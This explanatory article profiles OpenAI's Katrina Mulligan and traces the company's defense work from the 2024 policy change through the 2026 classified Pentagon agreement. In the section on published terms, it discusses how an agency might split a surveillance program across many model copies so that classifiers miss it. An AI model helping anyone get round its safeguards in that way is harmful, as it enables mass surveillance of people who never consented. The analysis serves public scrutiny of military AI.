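# Katrina Mulligan on OpenAI's work with national security and defense

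## From the Pentagon to OpenAI, 2024

Katrina Mulligan is head of national security partnerships at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. She joined in early 2024 as its first hire for national security work, after more than fifteen years in the US government. OpenAI had just dropped a rule against military use of its products. Two years later it agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, which hold secret information and are closed to the public internet. According to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*, Mulligan was a key figure in those talks, and when chief executive Sam Altman took questions from the public about the agreement, he called on her to help answer them. Because she helped negotiate the terms and defended them, her views on what the government may do with AI matter more than most.

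Mulligan began her career in politics, as Barack Obama's paralegal and the first person he hired for his Senate campaign. She finished a law degree at UCLA in 2007. In 2013, when she was on the National Security Council staff at the White House, the National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the government was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. According to the Blavatnik School of Government (2025) at Oxford, which hosted her for a talk, she was Director for Disclosures Response and managed the government's response to the leak. Her LinkedIn page, as quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, says more narrowly that she "led the media and public policy response". Given this background, the newsletter finds it unsurprising that Mulligan later believed Pentagon officials who said existing law was sufficient to prevent abuse. This infers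 her motive from her résumé, and a year spent on the Snowden affair could as easily have made someone wary of secret interpretations of the law.

Mulligan worked on national security at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, first as managing director and later as acting vice president (Sunnylands, *Katrina Mulligan*). Under President Biden she was principal deputy assistant secretary of defense for special operations and low-intensity conflict, in the civilian office that oversees US Special Operations Command. Her last government post was chief of staff to Army Secretary Christine Wormuth. Burke quotes the journalist Seth Harp speculating that her special operations connections could help OpenAI win work from the Pentagon's classified "black budget", but reports no such contract (*How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex*, 2026).

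Accounts differ on when Mulligan joined OpenAI. In July 2025, on the Aspen Security Forum panel *Cracking the Code* (2025), she said she had started "about a year and a half ago", which would be around the beginning of 2024. Burke gives February 2024. The trade site ClearanceJobs reported that ChatGPT was barely six months old when she joined, which would mean mid-2023, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Mulligan's own account is more reliable. She also recalled that nobody else at the company then had a national security background, except perhaps Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs.

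### Why Mulligan joined

Mulligan explained her reasons most fully in UCLA School of Law's March 2026 interview, *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security*. She said AI was the first technology of such consequence in American history that private companies were developing without direct government involvement. She also knew how hard it is to get the government to act without an emergency. She concluded that AI companies would make the decade's most important national security decisions, and that she had something to contribute there. She gave an Oxford audience a more personal reason in October 2025. According to *Katrina Mulligan on AI, security, and the race to the future*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, her years in public service had shown her that smart people with good intentions do not always make good decisions.

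Her historical claim is partly right. She told UCLA that the government was "a direct stakeholder" in electricity, nuclear fission, the internet, the human genome project and GPS. GPS fits best because the Defense Department began it in 1973 and paid for the satellites, and the military still runs it. The internet grew out of a network that the Pentagon's research agency funded from the late 1960s. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938 without American help, but the US Army ran the project that used it to build a bomb. The genome project was a government program from the start, though a private company, Celera, competed to finish first.

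The claim "the first time in American history" is wrong as it stands, because electricity, the telephone and the airplane are all exceptions. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882 with private money. State commissions began to regulate the industry about a generation later, and the federal government did not build dams and finance rural power lines on a large scale until the 1930s. Alexander Graham Bell developed the telephone with private backers, and the Wright brothers paid for their own airplane; the Army bought its first one in 1909. The electricity example is awkward for Mulligan because it is also her favorite comparison. At the Aspen Security Forum she called it the best analogy for the present moment and said its makers had the government's help in making it safe, though that help came later.

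"No direct government involvement" is also an overstatement. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was already working with OpenAI in January 2024, and the UCLA interview appeared days after the company's classified agreement with the Pentagon. It is more accurate to say that companies fund frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and decide how to train them and when to release them, while the government is mostly a customer. Mulligan told the Aspen Security Forum that there was no "real regulation or oversight" of how companies choose the values they train into a model.

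That is enough to support her conclusion about where the decisions happen, and the history adds little. But the premise that private companies make such important decisions equally supports the conclusion that Congress has a reason to take some of them back. An experienced official who joins one of these companies brings expertise to those decisions, though the company still makes them.

### The end of the ban on military use, January 2024

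Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do with its models, prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then rewrote the policy to tell users not to "harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example, and removed the words "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion; the public learned of it from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

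The narrower rule still prohibited many uses of OpenAI's tools. In a statement to The Washington Times (2024), OpenAI said nobody could use them to harm people, develop weapons, conduct communications surveillance or destroy property. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the prohibitions on weapons, injury and property damage also applied to the military. Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* reports an interpretation that OpenAI could now supply software to help defense analysts interpret data or write code. Palazzolo noted in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change could give the company access to a lucrative market.

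OpenAI gave two explanations for the change, and they are hard to reconcile. Felix first said the rewrite was meant to produce universal principles that ordinary users could remember, then added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, and needed a policy that allowed the discussion. The company told The Washington Times that the old word "military" had left it unclear whether such projects were permissible. Makanju was blunter at the World Economic Forum in Davos that week. She said the old rule had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", in remarks that Futurism quotes from Bloomberg. She said OpenAI now wanted to work on open-source security software and on preventing suicide among veterans. If the old rule was a blanket prohibition, removing it changed the substance of the policy, even if it also made the policy easier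 to read.

Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, supports Makanju's description. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she recalls a complete prohibition on military use in 2021 and calls the 2024 replacement "light on specifics". Outside experts objected to what the new wording could allow. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the company had moved from a plain prohibition to an emphasis on flexibility and legal compliance. Much of what happens in war is lawful, so a rule based on legality excludes little of it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, argued that a company cannot contribute to a fighting system and disclaim any part in the weapon, because the weapon depends on the command and control systems around it.

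The war in Ukraine offers some support for Suchman's point. Semafor notes that Ukrainian forces used software that analyzes large amounts of data to alert artillery crews to Russian targets, which let the crews fire much faster. Such software does not itself develop or fire weapons, and it would have been hard to say whether OpenAI's new wording prohibited it.

No source credits Mulligan with the policy change, which Felix and Makanju explained. Burke dates her arrival to a month after the change, while her own rough account puts the two at about the same time. Burke presents the hire as a consequence of the new policy. That is the more natural order, since a company that had just allowed itself to work with the Pentagon needed someone who knew the institution.

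### The October 2024 statement

By the autumn OpenAI was looking for military customers. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) described the company's partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private companies quickly. In August, Microsoft and the data company Palantir had also agreed to offer AI services, including OpenAI's GPT-4, to defense and intelligence agencies in classified settings. Software needs accreditation, the government's formal approval of a system for data of a given sensitivity, before it can run on a classified network. A newcomer can get onto these networks faster through a supplier whose systems are already accredited.

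On October 24, 2024, the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, and OpenAI (2024) published its own position the same day. OpenAI said it was already helping DARPA defend critical networks, reducing paperwork at the US Agency for International Development, and working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on bioscience research. It also gave examples of work that might follow, including logistics, translation, summarizing documents, and studying how to reduce civilian harm, none of which would involve a model in decisions to fire weapons.

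In a brief discussion of limits, OpenAI wrote that its policies prohibit anyone from using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons", or to infringe on basic rights. It did not name communications surveillance, which it had included in its January statement to the press. The omission proves little, since the October 2024 statement summarizes the policy and does not replace it. Still, the statement left unclear whether an intelligence agency could use ChatGPT to sort through intercepted messages.

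OpenAI's Product Policy and National Security teams lead a formal review of each proposed use. They check it against the company's usage policies and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. Under safety, OpenAI says it wants AI to reduce risks and protect human rights. These values are mostly aims, and people acting in good faith could cite them to approve or refuse the same contract. OpenAI called for "oversight" of government uses of AI but committed itself only to internal review. It named no outside reviewer and did not promise to publish its decisions.

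Mulligan has made no known public comment on the October statement. Cherwell reports that at Oxford a year later she discussed the frameworks OpenAI uses to decide when and how to deploy AI, but it gives no detail. Asked there what concerned her most, she named mass surveillance, removing humans from decisions, and weapon development. She has also said that OpenAI deliberately began its national security partnerships with the national laboratories because "they were ready", as she told a conference covered by ClearanceJobs. The company's own record is slightly less clear, since its DARPA work was under way by January 2024.

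### The Anduril partnership

On December 4, 2024, just under six weeks after the statement, the weapons maker Anduril Industries announced a partnership with OpenAI to improve defenses against drone attacks on US and allied forces. ASDNews carried Anduril's release as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). Anduril builds military drones and the software that connects them to other equipment. Counter-drone systems detect hostile drones and intercept them in the air, as Stone and Jain explained for Reuters.

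OpenAI and Anduril said they would explore how AI models could combine urgent data quickly, relieve human operators and give them a clearer picture of what was happening, according to the text in Unmanned Airspace. They planned to train the models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations. The results would feed into Lattice, the Anduril software that the Pentagon was already trying out in the Pacific and the Middle East. In Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*, an Anduril spokesperson said the models would help assess threats more quickly and accurately, so that operators could "make better decisions while staying out of harm's way". By that description, a model assesses the threat from incoming data and a person decides how to respond. The companies did not disclose the price.

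OpenAI called the work defensive because it was meant to stop unmanned aircraft that threaten troops. Altman said it would protect American military personnel. Some of his employees were unconvinced. They asked how OpenAI would keep the technology from being used against aircraft carrying people, according to internal messages that The Washington Post obtained and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarizes. One accused the company of playing down what it means to work with a weapons manufacturer. Others supported the deal. Executives replied that the collaboration covered only defensive systems and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI whatever OpenAI did. Some employees answered that the United States arms authoritarian allies.

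OpenAI has a fair case that this work is defensive. Shooting down a drone kills nobody on board, and protecting a base from attack is about as clear an example of defense as war offers. The work is harder to reconcile with the company's own rules, because an interceptor is a weapon and destroys property. It is compatible with the October statement only if the model counts as separate from the system it informs, a separation Suchman had rejected in January. Shoker rejects it too, and advises readers to be alert when a company describes its technology as not "offensive", as Google did in 2018 when its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used its image recognition software. OpenAI's executives reportedly answered their own staff with an assurance about purpose, which included no technical limit that would hold if the purpose changed.

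Critics saw the partnership as completing OpenAI's turn to military work, though what OpenAI agreed to in 2026 would take that turn further. Lazzaro had written in October that OpenAI was seeking out uses it had forbidden a year earlier. Burke later treated the policy change, the recruitment of former officials and the Anduril deal (which the article misdates to June 2025) as parts of one effort to win defense money. In eleven months OpenAI did go from prohibiting military use to helping with a system meant for combat, but it is harder to show that it was following a single plan. Burke states outright that OpenAI was out to profit from warfare, but only suggests that the company may have planned the 2024 change to cover its losses. OpenAI was also moving with its industry. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* points out that its rival Anthropic had partnered with Palantir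 to supply US intelligence and defense agencies a month before the Anduril deal.

Mulligan has made no known direct statement about Anduril either. In June 2025 she told an audience that she was working on four projects, involving the national laboratories, the Defense Department, the intelligence community and the industrial base, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that she gave few details. She came closest to the subject the following month at the Aspen Security Forum, when the moderator asked about AI on the battlefield. "I would advise that we not start there," Mulligan said. She wanted more testing before anyone relied on the models in war, and proposed beginning with the military health system. She did not mention OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, then seven months old, in her answer.

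## The argument for faster government adoption, from 2025

Despite her caution about the battlefield, Mulligan's main message at Aspen was that the government was adopting AI too slowly. She has often repeated it since, most fully in her March 2026 interview with UCLA School of Law. She argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that its benefits come when people build it into existing systems such as health care, logistics and defense. About 30% of Americans trust AI, against more than 70% of people in China and much of the rest of the world. Democracies could therefore be first to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, and still "lose the race on adoption". At Aspen, she agreed when the moderator put this more briefly as people being too scared to use AI.

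The electricity comparison fits the first half of this argument well. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. Mulligan made a similar point about government at a conference run by The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. She said that chat interfaces are only "the tip of the spear" and that each agency should find and rebuild the three to five processes that define its mission, according to ClearanceJobs. By the same logic, giving every civil servant a chatbot will not achieve much by itself.

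Her favorite example is Army contracting. In a talk that the AI Accelerator Institute summarizes, she said AI could save 500 hours of manual work on each of the 250,000 contracts the Army handles in a year. That comes to 125 million hours, or the working year of more than 60,000 people. Such a large total deserves some suspicion. It assumes that the average contract, including small purchases, involves 500 hours of work that software can do, so it is better read as an illustration of scale than as a forecast.

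### What the trust surveys show

The trust figures come from Edelman, a public relations firm that runs large annual surveys of trust in institutions. Its *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) gives 72% for China, 32% for the United States and 49% worldwide, so Mulligan quotes the survey fairly. A later Edelman poll, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), found a wider gap that October, with 87% in China and still 32% in the United States. Britain was at 36% and Germany at 39%. Edelman asks people to rate their trust on a nine-point scale and counts only the top four points as trust. This excludes people who pick the midpoint, so the results don't show that 68% of Americans distrust AI.

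It is less clear whether trust predicts use. In the October poll, 60% of Chinese employees said they used AI at work at least weekly, against 37% of Americans. Among Americans who hardly used it, 70% gave a reason related to trust, such as worry about their data. But Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age adults in the United States used AI, against 15.4% in China, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Its estimates for Norway and Ireland, both Western democracies, were above 40%.

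Both sources have weaknesses. Edelman surveyed people online, so it missed people who are offline. Microsoft extrapolates from activity on Windows computers, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in parts of China. The American figure has since risen to 31.3%, which Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) ranks 21st in the world. So the United States does lag behind many countries, but it is uncertain whether China is one of them.

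Mulligan's answer to distrust of AI is to have people use it. Cherwell reported that she told her Oxford audience, "You do not get fit by reading about working out." Edelman's poll gives this some support. In the four countries other than China, trust was 36 to 45 points higher among people who said AI had helped them understand complex ideas than among those who saw no effect. But people who already trust AI are more likely to use it and to credit it with helping, and a single poll cannot establish which causes which. More than two thirds of Americans who distrust AI also told Edelman that it was being forced on them. At Aspen, Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, said that adoption goes fastest when a military commander tells everyone to use AI. Such an order would increase use, but it might do little to increase trust.

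The step from public opinion to government agencies is the weakest part of the argument, because agencies do not choose software based on opinion polls. Americans' trust in AI was 32% in both of Edelman's 2025 surveys, yet that same year the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies. An earlier Edelman survey, quoted in Defense One's *Declining public trust in AI is a national-security problem* (2025), found that only 24% of Republicans trusted AI, against 38% of Democrats, yet a Republican administration pushed agencies to adopt it. Public distrust could still matter through Congress, as Defense One argues, if voters' hostility led members to cut research money.

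Officials have doubts of their own, which plausibly slow agencies more than the public's do. According to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), a Pentagon task force studied generative AI for almost 18 months before it largely approved the technology in December 2024, and the Marine Corps told its people to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". Officials are cautious because language models sometimes produce false information, and better models and published tests could ease that caution whatever the public thinks. In the UCLA interview, Mulligan moves from the public's trust to confidence that AI can work safely and effectively "for government purposes", as if they were the same problem.

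Edelman also found that fewer than one in five Americans were comfortable with the government's use of AI, while 46% of employees were comfortable with their employer's. In China about two thirds or more accepted the government's use. So Americans' distrust of AI depends partly on who is using it, and faster government adoption could increase that distrust. Defense One lists reasons for suspicion, including facial recognition at the US border, Israel's use of AI to plan strikes in Gaza, and a remark by Larry Ellison of Oracle that constant recording would keep citizens "on their best behavior".

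Defense One suggests that the features OpenAI offers agencies, such as control over data and visible reasoning, might also reassure the public. It compares them with proposals from the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit research group, for stronger privacy laws and independent audits. The comparison is strained because letting a national laboratory keep its own data and run a model on its own computers gives control to the laboratory. Citizens whose records are in that data gain nothing unless a law or an outside auditor limits what the laboratory may do.

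### Competition with China

Mulligan's urgency comes largely from China. In June 2025 she told Defense One that she had once been confident of a six-month to one-year lead over competitors, but now guessed that the United States was "at most a couple of months" ahead. A shorter lead strengthens her case for adoption, because if both countries have similar models, the advantage goes to whichever uses them better. At the Cipher Brief conference she said that US export controls, which limit sales of advanced technology such as AI chips to China, "matter", but that the United States also had to innovate faster. She named creativity, openness and speed as its advantages, and mentioned that about half of OpenAI's researchers were not "U.S. persons", a legal term that covers citizens and permanent residents.

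Her other concern is which country's models the rest of the world builds on. At the Aspen Security Forum, she said that developing countries were enthusiastic about AI, and that if they built on Chinese models they would also get those models' values. She said American companies are open about the values they instill and Chinese ones "are not". OpenAI does publish the Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave and why, and gives outsiders a standard to hold it to. But many Chinese companies are open in another way. They release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model, so researchers can test and retrain the models on their own computers. Researchers cannot do this with OpenAI's most capable models.

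Others reject the idea of a race. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, said it was "complete BS" to believe that China would not slow down if America did. If he is right, Mulligan loses her reason for haste, but not her whole case for adoption. She also told UCLA that public institutions are getting few new resources and need AI to improve their services, which would be true even without a rival. At Oxford, she said that no single company should dominate AI and that international cooperation would be vital.

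OpenAI's own lobbying puts more emphasis on the rivalry with China. On March 13, 2025, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, sent the White House proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan. OccupySF's *Open AI's Pitch to Trump*, a repost of an Intercept article, describes them as a plan for AI that maintains American dominance and thwarts China, and says OpenAI never reconciled this with its claim to work for all of humanity. The company's OpenAI for Countries program offers partnerships to other governments, which commit to invest in Stargate, its US data center project. The program's security document promises several layers of protection for the models, including hardware safeguards, and says these will grow stronger as the models become more capable (OpenAI). Mulligan has made no known public comment on the White House proposals or the program.

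### Procurement and the 2025 prototype contract

The Pentagon normally decides what it needs, writes the requirements and then asks companies to meet them. Mulligan told the Aspen audience that this fails for AI because the government does not know what it needs AI to do. "We have a better insight into what it should be doing than they do," she said. She wanted contracts that pay companies and officials to work out the uses together, and she credited the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) with trying this. She thought the next step was to train custom models on government data for tasks that have no commercial market.

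OpenAI had signed such a contract a month earlier, a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million that the Pentagon announced on June 16, 2025. It was an "other transaction agreement". These agreements are exempt from standard federal contract terms, and officials settle the terms case by case, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors. OpenAI told DefenseScoop that the applications were "yet to be determined" and that the project could lead to a follow-on production agreement (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*). In July CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI with the same $200 million ceiling, alongside OpenAI's.

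The $200 million headline figure is a ceiling and overstates the money committed. The official notice on the website of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025, shows that the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at the start. In March 2026 HigherGov, a site that republishes federal contract records, still showed about $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling, with the end date pushed back a year to June 2027. Mulligan told DefenseScoop that the ceiling reflected the department's trust in OpenAI, but a ceiling costs the Pentagon nothing. A small commitment is sensible for a first exploration because the government can walk away cheaply.

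OpenAI and the Pentagon also described the work differently. OpenAI (2025) said the pilot would show how AI could transform the department's "administrative operations", and gave health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defense as examples. The official notice covers "both warfighting and enterprise domains". A CDAO official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon wanted agentic workflows, in which AI performs a series of tasks with little supervision, partly to "increase Joint Force lethality". OpenAI said its ban on developing or using weapons still applied. A planning tool could comply with that ban and still help a unit fight, but someone who read only OpenAI's announcement would have expected mostly administrative work.

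Mulligan is right that officials cannot write good requirements for a technology they have barely used. But a company paid to discover the government's needs may find needs that its own product meets. Hiring four competitors reduces that risk, since each can challenge the others' proposals, but all four gain if they conclude that the government needs more AI. Mulligan offered a partial answer at the Defense One Tech Summit in June 2025, where she said the "most brilliant ideas" would come from the people who serve, once they had the tools (Washington Technology's *AI companies see openings to improve federal, defense operations* (2025)). That fits poorly with her claim at Aspen three weeks later that the companies know better than the government what it should be doing, unless she meant that senior officials lack that knowledge and the users have it.

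### How agencies got access

OpenAI gave the national laboratories the deepest access. It announced the partnership in January 2025, and its purposes included cybersecurity, energy infrastructure and nuclear security, according to Michigan Public (2025). By June, OpenAI had delivered the weights of o3, one of its reasoning models, to Los Alamos on hard drives. Mulligan said at Aspen that the company had never before placed its weights outside its own infrastructure, and that o3 now ran on a classified government supercomputer. This lets scientists use the model with secret data without sending anything to OpenAI, but it also makes it harder for the company to see how they use the model or to withdraw it.

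Mulligan told Defense One that OpenAI was "absolutely losing money" on the laboratories deal, and that its engineers could earn ten times as much on commercial work. That may well be true, but companies often accept early losses to win a large customer. The deal also gave OpenAI a proven classified installation to show the Pentagon.

In January 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT for other government agencies (R&D World). On June 16, the day of the Pentagon contract, it put its government work under one name, OpenAI for Government. The program offered agencies OpenAI's most capable models in secure environments, hands-on support, early information about upcoming products and, for a few customers, custom models for national security. At the Defense One summit, Mulligan said the program would have no "one uniform application" and that each use would involve its own trade-offs.

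In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, removed price as an obstacle to adoption. It arranged for agencies to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, at $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). The offer lasted a year and was open to the entire executive branch workforce, according to OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025). MeriTalk reported that it included training and 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would also bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for 3 million personnel (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026).

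In September 2026 GSA announced a 27-month successor to the $1 deal, due to start on October 1, under which agencies get a 50% discount but pay for what they use. A nearly free year is a good way to let people try a product and a standard way to sell one. An agency that has rebuilt its work around ChatGPT will find it costly to leave when the price rises. Mulligan has made no known public comment on ChatGPT Gov or on either GSA deal.

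### Limits and risks

In 2025 the limits Mulligan favored were mostly about order. She wanted the military to use AI first for health care and "boring back office things", and for war fighting only after more testing. In health care she hoped AI could help with traumatic brain injury. When asked at Aspen whether AI could help the Pentagon pass an audit, which it had by then failed seven years in a row, she answered "1,000% yes". Her own sales material went beyond health care and office work, though. She told the same audience that OpenAI had shown officials what its models could do for drone development and for geospatial intelligence, the analysis of satellite images and maps.

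She was more tentative about the hardest cases. At Aspen, she said mass surveillance and taking humans out of critical decisions were not things OpenAI was "in the business of doing right now". She did not know what the future would hold, and thought the company would need to "stress test" its policy lines as models became more capable. Stress testing makes sense for war fighting, because a model that makes fewer errors is safer to rely on. But a model that sorts millions of private messages accurately is more dangerous to privacy than one that does it badly, so better performance is a reason to hold the line on surveillance more firmly. Mulligan did not say which way she expected the lines to move.

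At Aspen, Emma Belcher, who leads Ploughshares, a foundation that works to reduce nuclear threats, pressed Mulligan on testing. Belcher said recent studies had found that war games relying on AI escalated to nuclear use disproportionately often. Mulligan replied that she did not know the studies, and that a war game OpenAI had just hosted at Aspen "didn't lead to that outcome". One game is very weak evidence about how often such games escalate. Mulligan then said that the government must certify every year that its nuclear weapons still work, and that this was getting harder without test explosions. She hoped AI would help scientists at the national laboratories keep certifying the weapons, so that the United States could go longer without testing. That would be a benefit, but calculations about aging warheads do not address Belcher's question about the advice a model gives in a crisis.

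Mulligan has given different answers about what worries her most. At Aspen she said the biggest risk from AI, and her greatest worry, was to keep "doing things the same way". Three months later at Oxford, she instead listed surveillance, automated decisions and weapons. When UCLA asked in March 2026 what kept her up at night, she again named people who see no need to change how they work. A person can hold all these worries at once, and audiences differ, but the worries can be reasons for opposite decisions, such as when an agency wants to use a model quickly on Americans' personal data. An agency that waits too long can usually still adopt AI later, though it loses something by the delay. Removing a surveillance system is much harder once officials depend on it, which is a reason to give the Oxford worries priority in such cases.

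## The classified Pentagon agreement, February and March 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. This wording, more often quoted as "all lawful purposes", lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. Hegseth also told officials to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military work, as procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) recounts in *Military AI Policy by Contract*.

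Anthropic, whose Claude was then the only frontier model running on the Pentagon's classified networks, would not accept it without exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. By the last day the talks had narrowed to surveillance. The Atlantic reported that the Pentagon wanted to analyze bulk data on Americans, such as GPS coordinates and credit card transactions. Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's wording would have stopped staff from even searching LinkedIn, according to Understanding AI.

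On Friday, February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. The label can bar military contractors from using a company's products in their Pentagon work. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement that night. Anthropic's designation became formal in early March. By March 10 the company had sued in federal court in California and was preparing another challenge in the appeals court in Washington.

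Michael called Altman on Wednesday, and within a day they had a rough framework for a deal. On Friday afternoon, before the announcement, Mulligan and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, spoke at a staff meeting. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that one of them said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly through his blog posts, but does not identify which of them said it. Staff also heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal for OpenAI's leaders to accept.

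### The published terms

The next day, OpenAI published its red lines and part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The red lines are uses the company says it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

The contract allows the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. It bars them from directing autonomous weapons on their own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Similarly, it requires a person to approve other high-stakes decisions only where a rule already requires it.

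Few such rules exist for weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security law expert, says that only Pentagon policy regulates autonomous weapons specifically. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The contract cites the 2023 version of the directive and requires rigorous testing before deployment. Testing could keep an unreliable weapon from being deployed, but the Pentagon decides what counts as passing.

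OpenAI also agreed only to cloud deployment, in which its models run in data centers and the Pentagon reaches them over a network. This keeps them off drones that have to work without a connection. OpenAI said that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, but Astral Codex Ten answers that a model in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, as human pilots already do. The danger is limited for now because, as Understanding AI points out, frontier models need too much computing power to fit in a drone and are not built for accurate real-time targeting. Engineers may solve both problems before the contract ends.

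The most useful protection is probably the safety stack, OpenAI's name for the technical safeguards around a model, such as trained refusals and classifiers that flag misuse. A classifier can block a request before anyone acts on the answer, whereas a contract dispute is usually settled months or years later. The safeguards work best when a single request is plainly improper. If an agency divided a surveillance program among many copies of a model, each copy might see too little to recognize the program.

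The safety stack also poses a legal problem, because it could block a use that the law permits. Tillipman asks which contract term would then prevail. Altman told staff that the government would not force a model to do something it refused, and said on X that OpenAI decides what system to build. OpenAI has said it keeps "full discretion" over the stack, but none of the clauses it published grants this, and Hegseth's January memo weighs against such discretion. Altman later told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests he was counting on goodwill as well as the contract.

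Finally, OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work with the Pentagon and might notice a pattern across many harmless-looking requests. But the Pentagon has more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, and an engineer who exposed a classified program would risk their career and possibly prosecution. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke its terms, but Tillipman notes that the misuse would already have happened by then.

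### Mulligan's defense

Mulligan defended the agreement on LinkedIn and in a public question session on X on Saturday evening, February 28. She mainly argued that several safeguards working together protect better than a single contract provision. "Usage policies, on their own, are not a guarantee of anything," she wrote, as quoted by Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. She said Anthropic had depended mainly on such policies because its classified models ran with reduced or removed guardrails. She said OpenAI's deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement", including Anthropic's.

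She is right that a written promise does not stop anyone from typing a request. Her comparison with Anthropic is much harder to support. According to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, which draws partly on private sources, Anthropic's classified model also had refusals, classifiers and engineers on hand. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who answered questions alongside Mulligan, replied that Anthropic itself had disclosed that its national security model refuses less often when handling classified material, but a model that refuses less often can still have guardrails. Since neither company has published its full contract, outsiders cannot check which has more protections, let alone whose work better.

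Mulligan also accused critics of inconsistency. She wrote that they did not trust the government to follow the law, yet believed it would have obeyed Anthropic's red lines, and that "we cannot have it both ways." The blogger thezvi, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, calls this an excellent point but answers that the Pentagon could not have hidden a large breach from Anthropic. Also, most officials do not set out to break agreements, but many will read a vague one in their own favor, and an explicit prohibition helps with them even if it does not stop a dishonest official. Her argument also weakens the case for relying on OpenAI's own contract clauses, which leaves more depending on the safety stack, about which the company has published very little.

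#### Which law applies

The next dispute was over whether the contract would protect against later changes in the law. Mulligan said it would, because OpenAI had accepted "all lawful uses" but required the Pentagon to name in the contract the laws that limit it on surveillance and autonomy. When people asked how this protection would work, she said OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, took the same view.

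One side's intent does not settle what a contract means. The expert whom Astral Codex Ten consulted considered this reading highly non-standard and doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. Directive 3000.09 is the only authority that the published clauses cite with a date. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the Pentagon can change its own policies at any time, though Kahn reports that Bullock thought the contract did seem to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law.

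Even if Mulligan is right, freezing the law would not address Anthropic's complaint. Anthropic was worried about things that were already legal in February 2026, and they would stay legal under a promise to keep applying that month's law.

#### Commercially available data

The hardest questions were about commercially available information, meaning personal data, such as phone locations or browsing records, that anyone can buy from data brokers. Someone on X asked Mulligan whether the contract would let the Pentagon get or analyze such data at scale. She replied, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this," and added that this was a matter for federal law enforcement agencies.

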